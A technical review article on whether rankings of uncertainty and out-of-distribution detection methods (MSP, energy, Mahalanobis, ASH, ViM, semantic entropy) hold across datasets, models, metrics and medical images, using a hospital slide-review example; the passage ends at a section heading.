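# How stable are rankings of uncertainty and failure-detection methods across distributions?

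## What is being ranked, and what would count as a stable ranking?

Uncertainty estimation and failure detection are related fields of machine learning that try to tell how far each of a model's outputs should be trusted. A method in either field assigns a number, called the signal, to each input or output. Engineers use signals for gating, which means releasing an output only if its signal passes a threshold, and for escalation, which means sending a doubtful case to a person or a stronger model. Researchers compare the methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test data with known answers, and publish the scores as a ranking.

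Suppose a hospital uses a model to classify tissue slides, and its pathologists have time to check one output in five. They need a signal to choose which outputs to check. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses a similar case as motivation, in which a diagnostic model keeps classifying with high confidence when it should flag difficult cases for a person. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) starts from deployed vision models that accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors pass unnoticed.

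The hospital's team may well pick the method with the best published score. That is a sound choice if the methods rank in roughly the same order on the hospital's slides as on the benchmark. But the hospital's data will differ from the benchmark's in some respects, and researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. Inputs are in-distribution (ID) if they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

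### The signals

A neural classifier ends in one raw score per class, the logit fₖ(x) for class k and input x. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, p(k | x) = exp fₖ(x) / Σᵢ exp fᵢ(x), and people read these as probabilities. The simplest signal is the largest of them, the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = maxₖ p(k | x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline, and warned in the same paper against taking its values literally. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. MSP still helped distinguish correct predictions from errors and unfamiliar inputs, because correct predictions tended to get higher values.

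The maximum logit score is maxₖ fₖ(x), without the softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argued for it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with hundreds of classes. Some of those classes look alike, so the probability spreads across them and a familiar image gets a low MSP.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits into one number, the energy:

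E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x) / T)

Here T is a constant, 1 in the simplest case, and the signal is −E(x), which tends to be high for familiar inputs. When T = 1, the three signals satisfy log MSP(x) = maxₖ fₖ(x) + E(x). So if every logit rises by 5, the maximum logit and the negative energy also rise by 5, but MSP does not change. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number got almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

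The Mahalanobis distance comes from one layer further back. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the features φ(x), the list of numbers from which the network computes its logits. From the training data they estimate the mean of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The signal is

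M(x) = −(φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

where μ is the mean of the nearest class. This is minus a squared distance, in units that allow for the spread and correlation of the features. The name covers more than one procedure, though. On a test with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the plain version caught 54.5% of them while accepting 95% of the familiar ones. After Lee and colleagues perturbed each input slightly and combined several layers, it caught 96.4%. So two rankings that both list "Mahalanobis" may have ranked quite different things.

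All of these use a single network. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks on the same data, five by default, from different random starting weights, and average their probabilities: p(k | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k | x). When the networks disagree, the averaged distribution is flatter and its highest probability is lower. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, had already proposed a related method that needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units during training. Engineers can leave it on afterwards, run the same input many times, and use the average or spread of the outputs.

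Language models need something else, because two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to the same question and put two answers in one cluster if each implies the other. They then compute the entropy over the clusters:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

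In the simplest variant, P(c | x) is the share of samples that fall in cluster c. If seven of ten answers share one meaning, two share another and one stands alone, the entropy is 0.80 (with natural logarithms). If all ten agree, the entropy is 0, even if they all repeat the same mistake. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and say that their method targets arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical workflows, but the gate would miss errors that the model makes consistently.

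A language model can also state its confidence, for example by writing "80%" after an answer. This requires no access to the model's internals, so ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) could test 15 frontier models through prompts alone in *ConfidenceBench*. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an extensive study in which stated confidence was too high and no single way of prompting and scoring worked across models and datasets. Sometimes the reply contains no number that a program can read, a failure that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measures separately.

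### Four tasks and their scores

A ranking of signals is always specific to a task. In OOD detection, the signal has to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, whether or not the model's output is right. In failure detection, it has to separate the model's wrong outputs from its right ones, whatever caused the error. An input can easily be unfamiliar without causing an error, or cause an error without being unfamiliar. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is arguably an unfamiliar input, yet the classifier may label it correctly, while it can mislabel an ordinary bear as an ape.

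Selective prediction uses the same labels of right and wrong, but its score measures the model and the signal together. The model answers only the cases with the best signal. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, describe two versions of the problem, in which a user either fixes the tolerable risk and seeks the highest coverage or fixes the coverage and seeks the lowest risk. The hospital has in effect fixed its coverage at 80%, so its team would set the threshold to exclude the fifth of a held-out sample of slides with the lowest signals.

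The remaining task is calibration, which concerns the signal's values themselves. A signal is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs with a value of 0.8 are right.

The table uses six invented outputs to show how the usual scores work. The outputs are sorted by their signal, and the last two columns of each row show what happens if the threshold releases that output and every output above it.

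| Output | Signal | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.90 | right | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.80 | wrong | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.70 | right | 67% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.60 | right | 83% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.40 | wrong | 100% | 33% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher signal than a random negative one. With right outputs as the positives, four right and two wrong outputs make eight right-wrong pairs. Output 6 ranks below all four right outputs, so those four pairs are in the correct order. Output 3 ranks below outputs 1 and 2 but above outputs 4 and 5, which adds two more. The AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. A perfect signal would score 1, and guessing scores 0.5. For OOD detection, the calculation is the same, with familiar and unfamiliar inputs in place of right and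 wrong outputs.

FPR95, a metric for OOD detection, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. If the detector accepts 330 of 1,000 unfamiliar images at that threshold, FPR95 is 33%.

Plotting the last two columns of the table against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve doesn't have to rise steadily. Here the risk jumps to 33% when output 3 is released, then falls as more correct answers are released. AURC summarizes the curve as a single number, the area under it. AUGRC is a variant that counts released errors as a share of all cases. Lower is better for both.

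The standard summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts outputs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. With one bin above 0.75 and one below, the top three outputs have a mean confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.67, a gap of 0.22. The bottom three have a mean confidence of 0.57 and an accuracy of 0.67, a gap of 0.10, so ECE is 0.16. Halving all six signals preserves their order, so AUROC stays at 0.75 and the risk-coverage curve does not change, but ECE roughly doubles, to 0.30.

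Ranking and calibration are thus separate properties, and a table that orders models by one can mislead a reader who needs the other. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Apple's on-device language model stated about 99% confidence on average and had an ECE of 70.1 points. The ECE of Llama-3.2-3B, a model of comparable size, was 17.7 points lower. But the AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.47 for Apple's model and 0.52 for Llama, so neither model's confidence would help anyone decide which answers to check. The hospital needs only an order in which to send slides to its pathologists, so a ranking by ECE would be the wrong table for it to use.

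### What can differ between the benchmark and the use

The ID data may differ, and this can change the gap between two methods. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues compared MSP with the maximum logit on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found average AUROCs of 90.08% and 90.22%, which gave no reason to prefer either method. With Places365, a set of scenes in 365 classes, as the training data, MSP averaged 76.0% and the maximum logit 85.8%.

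Shifts also come in several kinds. Jaeger and colleagues separate shifts that keep the correct label among the known classes from shifts that introduce new classes. The first group includes blurred or noisy images, slides from another clinic, and unseen breeds of a known animal. New classes can be near-OOD, such as a meerkat shown to the classifier of apes and bears, or far-OOD, such as a house number. The best signal can depend on the kind of shift. For a vision transformer (a type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues report that MSP did better than Mahalanobis on corrupted images, with AURC values, multiplied by 1,000, of 9.8 and 16.0. Mahalanobis did better when the test added images of unknown classes from another collection, TinyImageNet, with 185 against 208 for MSP.

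Changing the model can do the same. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaging the softmax over 50 dropout runs gave a better (lower) AURC than plain MSP with a convolutional network, an older design, at 81 against 93. With the transformer, it gave a worse one, at 18 against 10. Some of the gap may come from the classifier, because Jaeger and colleagues tuned the transformer separately for each signal and AURC also counts the classifier's own mistakes. A team that adopts a method together with its training recipe gets both effects anyway.

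The task may also differ, most often because a team uses a ranking from OOD detection to choose a method for catching errors. Shin and Kim report that feature-based OOD detection methods consistently do worse than MSP at predicting failures.

The choice of metric can change which method ranks first, even when the data, model and task are fixed. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of textures. Energy had the better FPR95 (52.8% against 59.3% for MSP, where lower is better), but MSP had the better AUROC (88.5% against 85.2%). Images of house numbers produced the same split. FPR95 describes one threshold and AUROC averages over all of them, so a signal can be better at that one threshold and worse at others.

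Farquhar and colleagues found a similar crossing when they checked 150 factual claims from biographies written by GPT-4. Rejecting answers by semantic entropy left the most accurate remaining answers as long as the system answered more than 80% of the questions. Once it had rejected a fifth, P(True), a signal based on asking the model whether the claim is true, did slightly better. The hospital's threshold lies at that point, and an average over all thresholds would have hidden the crossing.

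### Three measures of stability

"The ranking is stable" can mean at least three things. One is that the whole order persists, and the usual measure of this is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of signals and checks whether the one that was ahead on the benchmark is still ahead in use. If there are no ties,

tau = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) / all pairs

so that 1 means an identical order and −1 a complete reversal. A cruder test looks only at the winner: is the best signal on the benchmark also the best in use? Regret, finally, measures the cost of the choice. It is the performance lost by using the chosen signal instead of the best available one for that setting.

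The table below gives invented AUROC scores for three signals. The scores are far apart in the left half and nearly tied in the right half.

| Signal | Wide gaps: benchmark | Wide gaps: in use | Near-ties: benchmark | Near-ties: in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.823 | 0.790 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.820 | 0.793 |

With wide gaps, the ranking reverses from A, B, C to C, B, A. All three pairs swap, so tau is (0 − 3)/3 = −1. The winner changes from A to C, and a team that chose A based on the benchmark has a regret of 0.81 − 0.70 = 0.11. This means that of every 100 random pairs of one right and one wrong output, A puts 11 fewer in the correct order than C would have. Choosing B would have given a regret of only 0.03.

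In the near-tied case, tau is again −1 and the winner again changes from A to C, but the regret is only 0.003. The team that chose A has lost almost nothing, and may reasonably keep the signal that takes the least compute to run. Chance alone could also produce this reversal. Three signals have six possible orders, so a random shuffle yields a tau of −1 one time in six.

Near-ties are common in real comparisons. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists an earlier result, pooled over various datasets, in which MSP scored an AUROC of 72.6%, dropout sampling 73.5% and an ensemble 72.8%. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 selective classification methods on 44 datasets and found no statistically significant difference between most of the methods. Low values of tau among nearly tied methods would be unsurprising and mostly harmless.

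A small gap on the benchmark does not, however, imply a small regret, because regret depends on the gap in use. MSP and the maximum logit were 0.14 points apart on CIFAR-10 and almost 10 points apart on Places365. The maximum logit was ahead throughout, so tau for the pair is 1, but a team that treated the CIFAR-10 result as a tie and picked MSP would have lost nearly 10 points on Places365.

Tau can also be high when the benchmark leader performs much worse than the best signal in use. Suppose five signals score 0.90, 0.89, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 on a benchmark, and 0.70, 0.85, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.60 in use. Only the top two have swapped, so nine of the ten pairs keep their order and tau is 0.8, which most readers would consider fairly stable. Yet the regret of choosing the benchmark leader is 0.15, more than in the complete reversal above. Tau gives every pair the same weight, including pairs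 of low-ranked signals that nobody would deploy.

For a team that has to pick one signal, regret is the measure closest to the decision, provided it is in the right units. The hospital should count regret in errors among the 80% of slides it releases without review, since a loss in AUROC may arise at thresholds it will never use. Regret also depends on which signals were tested, because it compares the chosen signal only with the best of those. A researcher who claims that one family of methods is generally better than another will find tau, or the share of settings in which the claim holds, more useful.

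None of the three measures detects a decline across all signals. If signals A, B and C fell from 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 to 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52, tau would be 1, the winner would be the same and the regret would be zero, even though the pathologists would be checking slides almost at random. If a signal falls clearly below 0.5, which is called an inversion, errors tend to look more reliable than correct predictions, and checking slides at random would generally catch more of the errors.

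## Does the best detector of unfamiliar inputs stay best on other data?

Researchers have tested the stability of rankings most thoroughly for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and since 2021 they have mostly found that the best detector changes with the data. Keeping the old one can reduce performance by anywhere from a fraction of a point to nearly all of it.

By 2021 the inventors of several detectors had each reported beating earlier methods, often on different ID and OOD datasets. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested three of these detectors with one standard procedure. The detectors were MSP, the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and perturbs each input slightly. They trained the same convolutional network on each of three ID datasets: CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, and SVHN, which contains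 images of house numbers. They then paired these with seven OOD datasets and dropped pairs with overlapping classes, which left 16 pairs.

Mahalanobis had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs and a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12, while ODIN beat MSP on 14. Tajwar and colleagues concluded that none of the three is inherently better, although a team that always chose Mahalanobis would have had the better detector in most comparisons. When they repeated the experiment with only a tenth of the training data and the same test images, Mahalanobis lost most of its comparisons. ODIN beat it on 13 pairs, and MSP beat it on nine. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to its covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate.

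### Forty methods on four benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to about 40 methods and four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (photographs in 1,000 classes) and ImageNet-200 (a subset of 200 of those classes). Each dataset has a near-OOD and a far-OOD group of test sets. Twenty of the methods are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier.

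The table shows results for three of those twenty methods. KNN measures how far an input's features lie from their nearest neighbours in the training data. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer, rescales the rest and then computes the energy score. Relative Mahalanobis takes the Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole. The scores are far-OOD AUROC in percent, with the rank among the post-hoc methods in brackets.

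| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 93.0 (2nd) | 82.4 (2nd) | 93.2 (2nd) | 90.2 (7th) |
| ASH | 78.5 (15th) | 80.6 (4th) | 93.9 (1st) | 95.7 (1st) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 92.2 (3rd) | 82.9 (1st) | 88.1 (14th) | 86.4 (14th) |

ASH leads on ImageNet-1K by two points but trails the best detector on CIFAR-10 by 15. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks for each of the smaller benchmarks, and ASH's score on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of only 2.6 points, so an unlucky run does not explain the gap. Rankings also change in the near-OOD groups, where KNN falls from first on CIFAR-10 to 15th on ImageNet-1K, while ASH rises from 16th to first.

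Zhang and colleagues used a larger network (ResNet-50) for ImageNet-1K than for the other datasets (ResNet-18). This cannot fully explain the change in rankings, since ASH already leads the far-OOD ranking on ImageNet-200 with the smaller network. Architecture does affect the rankings, though. When they replaced ResNet-50 with two transformers on ImageNet-1K, ASH and ReAct (another leader, which clips unusually large activations) got much worse, while Relative Mahalanobis got better.

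The ranking of method families also changed between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the best methods that alter the classifier's training beat the best post-hoc detectors by two or three points, but on ImageNet-1K the post-hoc detectors led.

The ranking of Mahalanobis and MSP also reverses between the two studies. Mahalanobis beat MSP on 14 of Tajwar and colleagues' 16 pairs, but in *OpenOOD v1.5* MSP beats Mahalanobis on all four benchmarks, for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. The studies share two ID datasets but differ in the network, OOD test sets and implementation details, and the published numbers are not enough to determine which of these differences is responsible.

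Some rankings were stable. Zhang and colleagues also trained ImageNet-1K classifiers with six kinds of data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). On near-OOD inputs, ASH ranked first, ReAct second and MSP third with five of the six. With the sixth, ReAct scored 0.2 points higher than ASH.

### From photographs to medical images

ImageNet and CIFAR consist mostly of everyday photographs. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical tasks: classifying cells in tissue slides, recognising instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and distinguishing brain scans of healthy people from those of Alzheimer's patients. It ranked the detectors by near-OOD AUROC, averaged over the tasks.

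Parts of the ImageNet ranking reversed on the medical tasks. MDSEns, a version of Mahalanobis that combines all layers of the network, has the lowest near-OOD score of any post-hoc detector on ImageNet-1K in *OpenOOD v1.5* (49.7%), but it came first on the medical tasks with 96.1%. Plain Mahalanobis, which uses one layer, rose from 17th to fourth. ASH fell from first to 12th with 57.6%, and MSP scored 53.2%, barely better than guessing.

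Gutbrod and colleagues call their result for MDSEns potentially misleading. The method uses early layers, where differences in colour and texture show up, so it is good at detecting images from another scanner or laboratory. It did much worse on cell images from the same scanner and institution as the training data, where only the cell type was new. It also learns its layer weights from both ID and OOD images, and those OOD images came from the same collections as the test images.

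Even without MDSEns, detectors based on features did better than those based on logits or probabilities. In the surgical videos, the classifier's mean confidence was 79% when it labelled a familiar image "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to unfamiliar instruments from a set of robotic operations on pigs. Detectors based on its logits or probabilities had an average AUROC of 33.7% on those operations, so they tended to rate the unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones.

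Scores differ widely between the tasks, which the averages don't show. ViM, which combines the energy with a measure of how far the features stray from the main directions of the training data, scored 98.4% on the brain scans and 62.7% on the tissue slides. No detector except MDSEns scored above 66% on the slides. If the hospital from the earlier example also wanted to flag unfamiliar slides and chose ASH because it leads on ImageNet-1K, it would get an AUROC of 56.0% on this benchmark. The best detector other than MDSEns would score about ten points higher, which would still hardly be good enough.

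### One architecture, 56 training recipes

A new benchmark usually changes several things at once, but in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) changed only the training recipe. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks and eight OOD test sets. The networks were all trained on ImageNet, but with different recipes, such as heavy data augmentation, contrastive learning or training against adversarial inputs.

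An analysis of variance attributed 34% of the spread in AUROC scores to the type of OOD data, which is unsurprising because some unfamiliar images are harder for every detector to spot. The next largest share, 21%, came from the interaction of model and detector, much more than either contributed on its own. Without the near-OOD sets, on which all detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

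The gap between two detectors can grow or shrink without changing sign, so an interaction of this kind does not necessarily mean that their order reverses. The ranks are more direct evidence of whether the order changes. SCALE, a successor of ASH that also rescales activations, had the best mean rank over the 56 models, but that rank was only 5.15 out of 21, whereas a reliably best detector would have a mean rank close to 1. Still, a statistical test clearly rejected the hypothesis that all the detectors are equally good on average.

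Krumpl and colleagues distinguish specialist detectors from generalists. The specialists SCALE, ASH and ReAct perform best or nearly best on the network trained with the original recipe, which is also the network researchers usually use to develop and test detectors. Other recipes change the activations that these methods manipulate. Among the generalists, GRAM, which compares feature statistics from many layers with those of the training data, lost 1.7 points on average when the recipe changed, and fDBD, which uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, lost 2.2.

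But GRAM's rank depends on the benchmark. Its mean rank of 6.54 is among the best in Krumpl and colleagues' study, but in *OpenOOD v1.5* it ranks 16th of 19 on ImageNet-1K for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, with the same architecture and nearly the same baseline accuracy. The test sets probably explain part of the difference. Two of the four types of OOD data in Krumpl and colleagues' study are synthetic patterns and images very unlike the training data, such as handwritten digits. The ImageNet benchmark in *OpenOOD v1.5* includes neither type.

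Detection did not reliably improve with classifier accuracy either. Averaged over all detectors, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the baseline's 76% and declined very slightly above that. A team that retrains its classifier for accuracy should therefore compare its detectors again, even if the inputs stay the same.

### Seventeen ID datasets and three vision-language models

Vision-language models make it easy to apply a detector to new data. They learn from images and their captions, and they classify an image by comparing it with the class names, without any training on the ID dataset. Detectors can then use the similarities in place of logits. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rankings also hold on new data by running seven detectors on 17 ID datasets with CLIP, the best-known model of this kind.

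Four of the seven detectors are familiar: MSP, the maximum logit, energy, and Mahalanobis. A fifth, MCM, is a variant of MSP for vision-language models. GL-MCM adds information from parts of the image. NegLabel adds thousands of words from WordNet, a lexical database, and treats an image as unfamiliar if it matches those words better than the class names. The table gives FPR95 (in percent, lower is better) for four detectors and some of the datasets.

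| ID dataset | NegLabel | Mahalanobis | Maximum logit | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 47 | 96 | 75 | 51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89 | 39 | 65 | 68 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 70 | 0 | 24 | 32 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 38 | 0 | 61 | 88 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 47 |
| Paintings | 50 | 90 | 99 | 83 |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 36.5 | 34.9 | 51.3 | 52.4 |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 89 | 96 | 100 | 96 |

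The last two rows leave out one texture dataset because some of its images also appear among the unfamiliar (OOD) images. Every detector, including the three not shown, accepts more than 80% of the unfamiliar images for at least one ID dataset. NegLabel has the lowest worst-case rate, at 89%. Mahalanobis has the lowest mean rate but is almost useless on ImageNet-1K.

NegLabel scores best on ImageNet-1K, so a team relying on that benchmark would choose it. Of the other 15 datasets, NegLabel is best or tied for best on eight, trails the best detector by at most 5 points on two, and trails it by 21 to 70 points on five. The average gap across the 15 datasets is about 15 points, but almost all of it comes from those last five, which the team could not have identified from the ImageNet-1K score.

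The comparison mixes two kinds of test. In a native setting, each ID dataset is paired with its own OOD images from *OpenOOD v1.5*, as CIFAR-100 and MNIST are in the table, so both the ID and OOD data change from one benchmark to the next. In a reference-shift setting, De la Jara and colleagues test different ID datasets against one shared pool of OOD images from the ImageNet benchmark. Any change in ranking there must come from the ID data, because the OOD images stay the same.

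Reference-shift tests also have weaknesses. De la Jara and colleagues did not remove every image in the pool that might belong to one of the ID classes, and they describe these tests as stress tests. Some of the tests change the style of the images as well as their content. When the ID data are drawings and the pool consists of photographs, a detector can score well by telling drawings from photographs. This may partly explain why Mahalanobis has an FPR95 of 0% on Quickdraw, a set of simple line drawings.

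De la Jara and colleagues then compared CLIP with two newer vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, using the five detectors that need neither WordNet nor a fit to the in-distribution features. They counted six styles of one collection as a single unit, which gave 13 units in total. The best detector differed between models in seven of these units, of which two were native settings and five were reference shifts.

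Some of these changes of winner matter much more than others. On Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, MSP is best with CLIP at 32.6%. With PE-Core it stays at 32.5%, while the maximum logit reaches 12.4%, so a team that kept MSP after switching models would have a regret of 20 points. On the collection of six styles, energy is best with CLIP and MSP with SigLIP2, but the regret from keeping energy would be only 0.6 points. The maximum logit is the best of the five with all three models on CIFAR-100, MNIST, and the sets of birds, food and pets.

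De la Jara and colleagues attribute the reversals to two properties of the similarities, level and sharpness, which different detectors use to different degrees.

### Are the test sets to blame?

The problem could lie in the test images rather than the methods. If an OOD collection contains a picture of a class that the classifier knows, a detector that accepts the picture is right, but the benchmark counts this as an error. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph of an igloo in ImageNet's validation set and in Places, one of the OOD sources in the traditional ImageNet protocol.

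*In or Out?* (2023) and *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) each built a cleaner set by hand. The first set, NINCO, has 5,879 images from 64 classes, and the second has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). *In or Out?* found that many detectors work better than earlier tests suggested once the mislabelled images are removed. However, most were still unreliable with an arbitrary classifier, and many combinations of detector and classifier failed even on simple synthetic images, where mislabelling is hardly an issue.

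Much of the evidence above also largely avoids this objection. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes NINCO in its near-OOD group for ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues removed about 2,500 overlapping images from the OOD sets for CIFAR-10. Krumpl and colleagues compared all 56 networks on the same OOD images, so any faulty images were included in every network's test. The objection applies more to the reference-shift results, because the pool was unfiltered.

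*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares old and cleaned test sets most directly. It tests 21 detectors on a strong ImageNet classifier, EVA02-L, and reports which had the lowest FPR95 on each set. Seven different detectors won on the 11 older sets. On three cleaned sets, Mahalanobis++, which scales all features to the same length before computing the distance, won twice, and NECO, another feature-based detector, won once. Cleaning may have removed some of the disagreement, but three sets are few, and one of them pools cleaned images from all 11 older sets. The winner still changed between NINCO and the ImageNet-OOD collection, both checked by hand.

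Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a set of unfamiliar images from the same source as the familiar ones. It consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to belong to none of the 1,000 classes. A member of the Mahalanobis family had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight classifiers tested, while ViM and another method each had the lowest on one. Even the best combination of classifier and detector accepted 64% of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

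Using a single source matters because even correctly labeled OOD images can differ from the training data in style as well as content, and a detector may react mainly to the style. *ImageNet-OOD* reports that energy, ViM and ReAct are more sensitive to changes in appearance than MSP, and that they flag restyled pictures of known classes more readily than pictures of new classes. In one example, all three rated an image as more familiar than 99% of the unfamiliar images. After a modest change in its appearance, ViM and ReAct rated it more familiar than only about 61% of them, although the correct label and the classifier's prediction had not changed.

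Whether that is a fault depends on the use. A hospital may want an alert when a new scanner produces slides that look different, or only when a new kind of cell appears. *OpenOOD v1.5* shows that this decision alone can reverse a ranking. In the standard near-OOD test on ImageNet-1K, MSP scored 76.0%, SHE (which compares features with stored class patterns) 73.8% and GradNorm (which uses gradients) 73.0%. Zhang and colleagues then added blurred, restyled and resampled pictures of the known classes to the inputs that a detector should accept. With the same network and the same OOD images, the order reversed, though the gaps were small, with GradNorm at 62.7%, SHE at 61.2% and MSP at 60.8%.

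### Which detectors stay near the top?

No detector is best everywhere, but one that is never far behind may be good enough for a team. The next table combines near-OOD results from *OpenOOD v1.5* and *OpenMIBOOD*, with each detector's rank and, in brackets, its regret in points of AUROC. It omits MDSEns because of the doubts about its medical result.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K | Medical average |
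|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 3rd (2.0) | 14th (6.1) | 1st (0) |
| KNN | 1st (0) | 15th (7.1) | 4th (9.2) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 2nd (0.8) | 4th (1.2) | 6th (16.9) |
| Mahalanobis | 10th (6.4) | 17th (22.7) | 3rd (2.1) |
| ReAct | 9th (3.5) | 2nd (0.8) | 10th (22.1) |
| ASH | 16th (15.4) | 1st (0) | 11th (23.2) |
| MSP | 5th (2.6) | 7th (2.2) | 16th (27.6) |

Relative Mahalanobis is the steadiest detector by rank, never placing lower than sixth, but ViM is the steadiest by regret. ViM places 14th on ImageNet-1K but trails the best detector by only 6 points, because many detectors score close together there. Relative Mahalanobis trails by 17 points in sixth place on the medical tasks. ViM is also among the top five on all four far-OOD benchmarks in *OpenOOD v1.5*, and Gutbrod and colleagues call it the closest thing to a method for both natural and medical images. But ViM reacts strongly to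 changes of style, so it is better suited to teams that want images from a new scanner flagged than to teams that don't.

For a classifier with an unusual training recipe, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis. For a network with standard training, they consider the top detectors on established benchmarks a reasonable choice. Rozumnyi and colleagues found something similar for newer classifiers, where the Mahalanobis variants with normalised features won most often, but their lead was small. With ResNet-50, for example, the best detector was only 2.1 points ahead of the runner-up, and each score is uncertain by up to about 4 points because the test set has 655 images.

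## Do methods that spot unfamiliar inputs also catch the model's errors?

Methods that spot unfamiliar inputs often don't catch the model's errors. Teams usually want to spot these inputs because they expect the model to fail on them, but a model can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one. Suppose the hospital's classifier has labelled 1,000 slides, 100 of them from a new scanner.

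| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar slides | 840 | 60 |
| Slides from the new scanner | 60 | 40 |

The classifier gets 40% of the new scanner's slides wrong, compared with about 7% of the familiar ones. But most of its errors are on familiar slides, because there are nine times as many of those. A perfect OOD detector would flag the 100 unfamiliar slides, which contain 40 of the 100 errors. The pathologists have time to check 200 slides, so they could also check 100 familiar ones at random and would find about seven more errors. With a perfect failure detector, they would find all 100 errors by checking only 100 slides.

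The overlap is larger if the unfamiliar slides show a kind of cell the classifier has no label for. The classifier then gets all 100 wrong, and the perfect OOD detector catches 100 of 160 errors.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated this perfect detector with real classifiers. It paired each of three ID datasets with nine OOD sets and tested two network architectures, for 54 scenarios in total. The OOD sets contained new classes, altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) or adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to cause errors. With new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios. It missed more with altered and adversarial images, and it rejected many correct predictions. The new classes in these tests came as whole datasets. Where new classes are rarer, as they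 probably are in a hospital, the detector would miss a larger share of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues then compared how well six real detectors caught unfamiliar inputs and how well they caught errors. The detectors were MSP and energy, each with and without ReAct, plus Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box, which rejects an input whose features fall outside the range of the training data. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar inputs. Differences in strictness may partly explain this, because Outside-the-Box has a fixed boundary, while each of the other detectors used the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms.

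### Many signals, many kinds of failure

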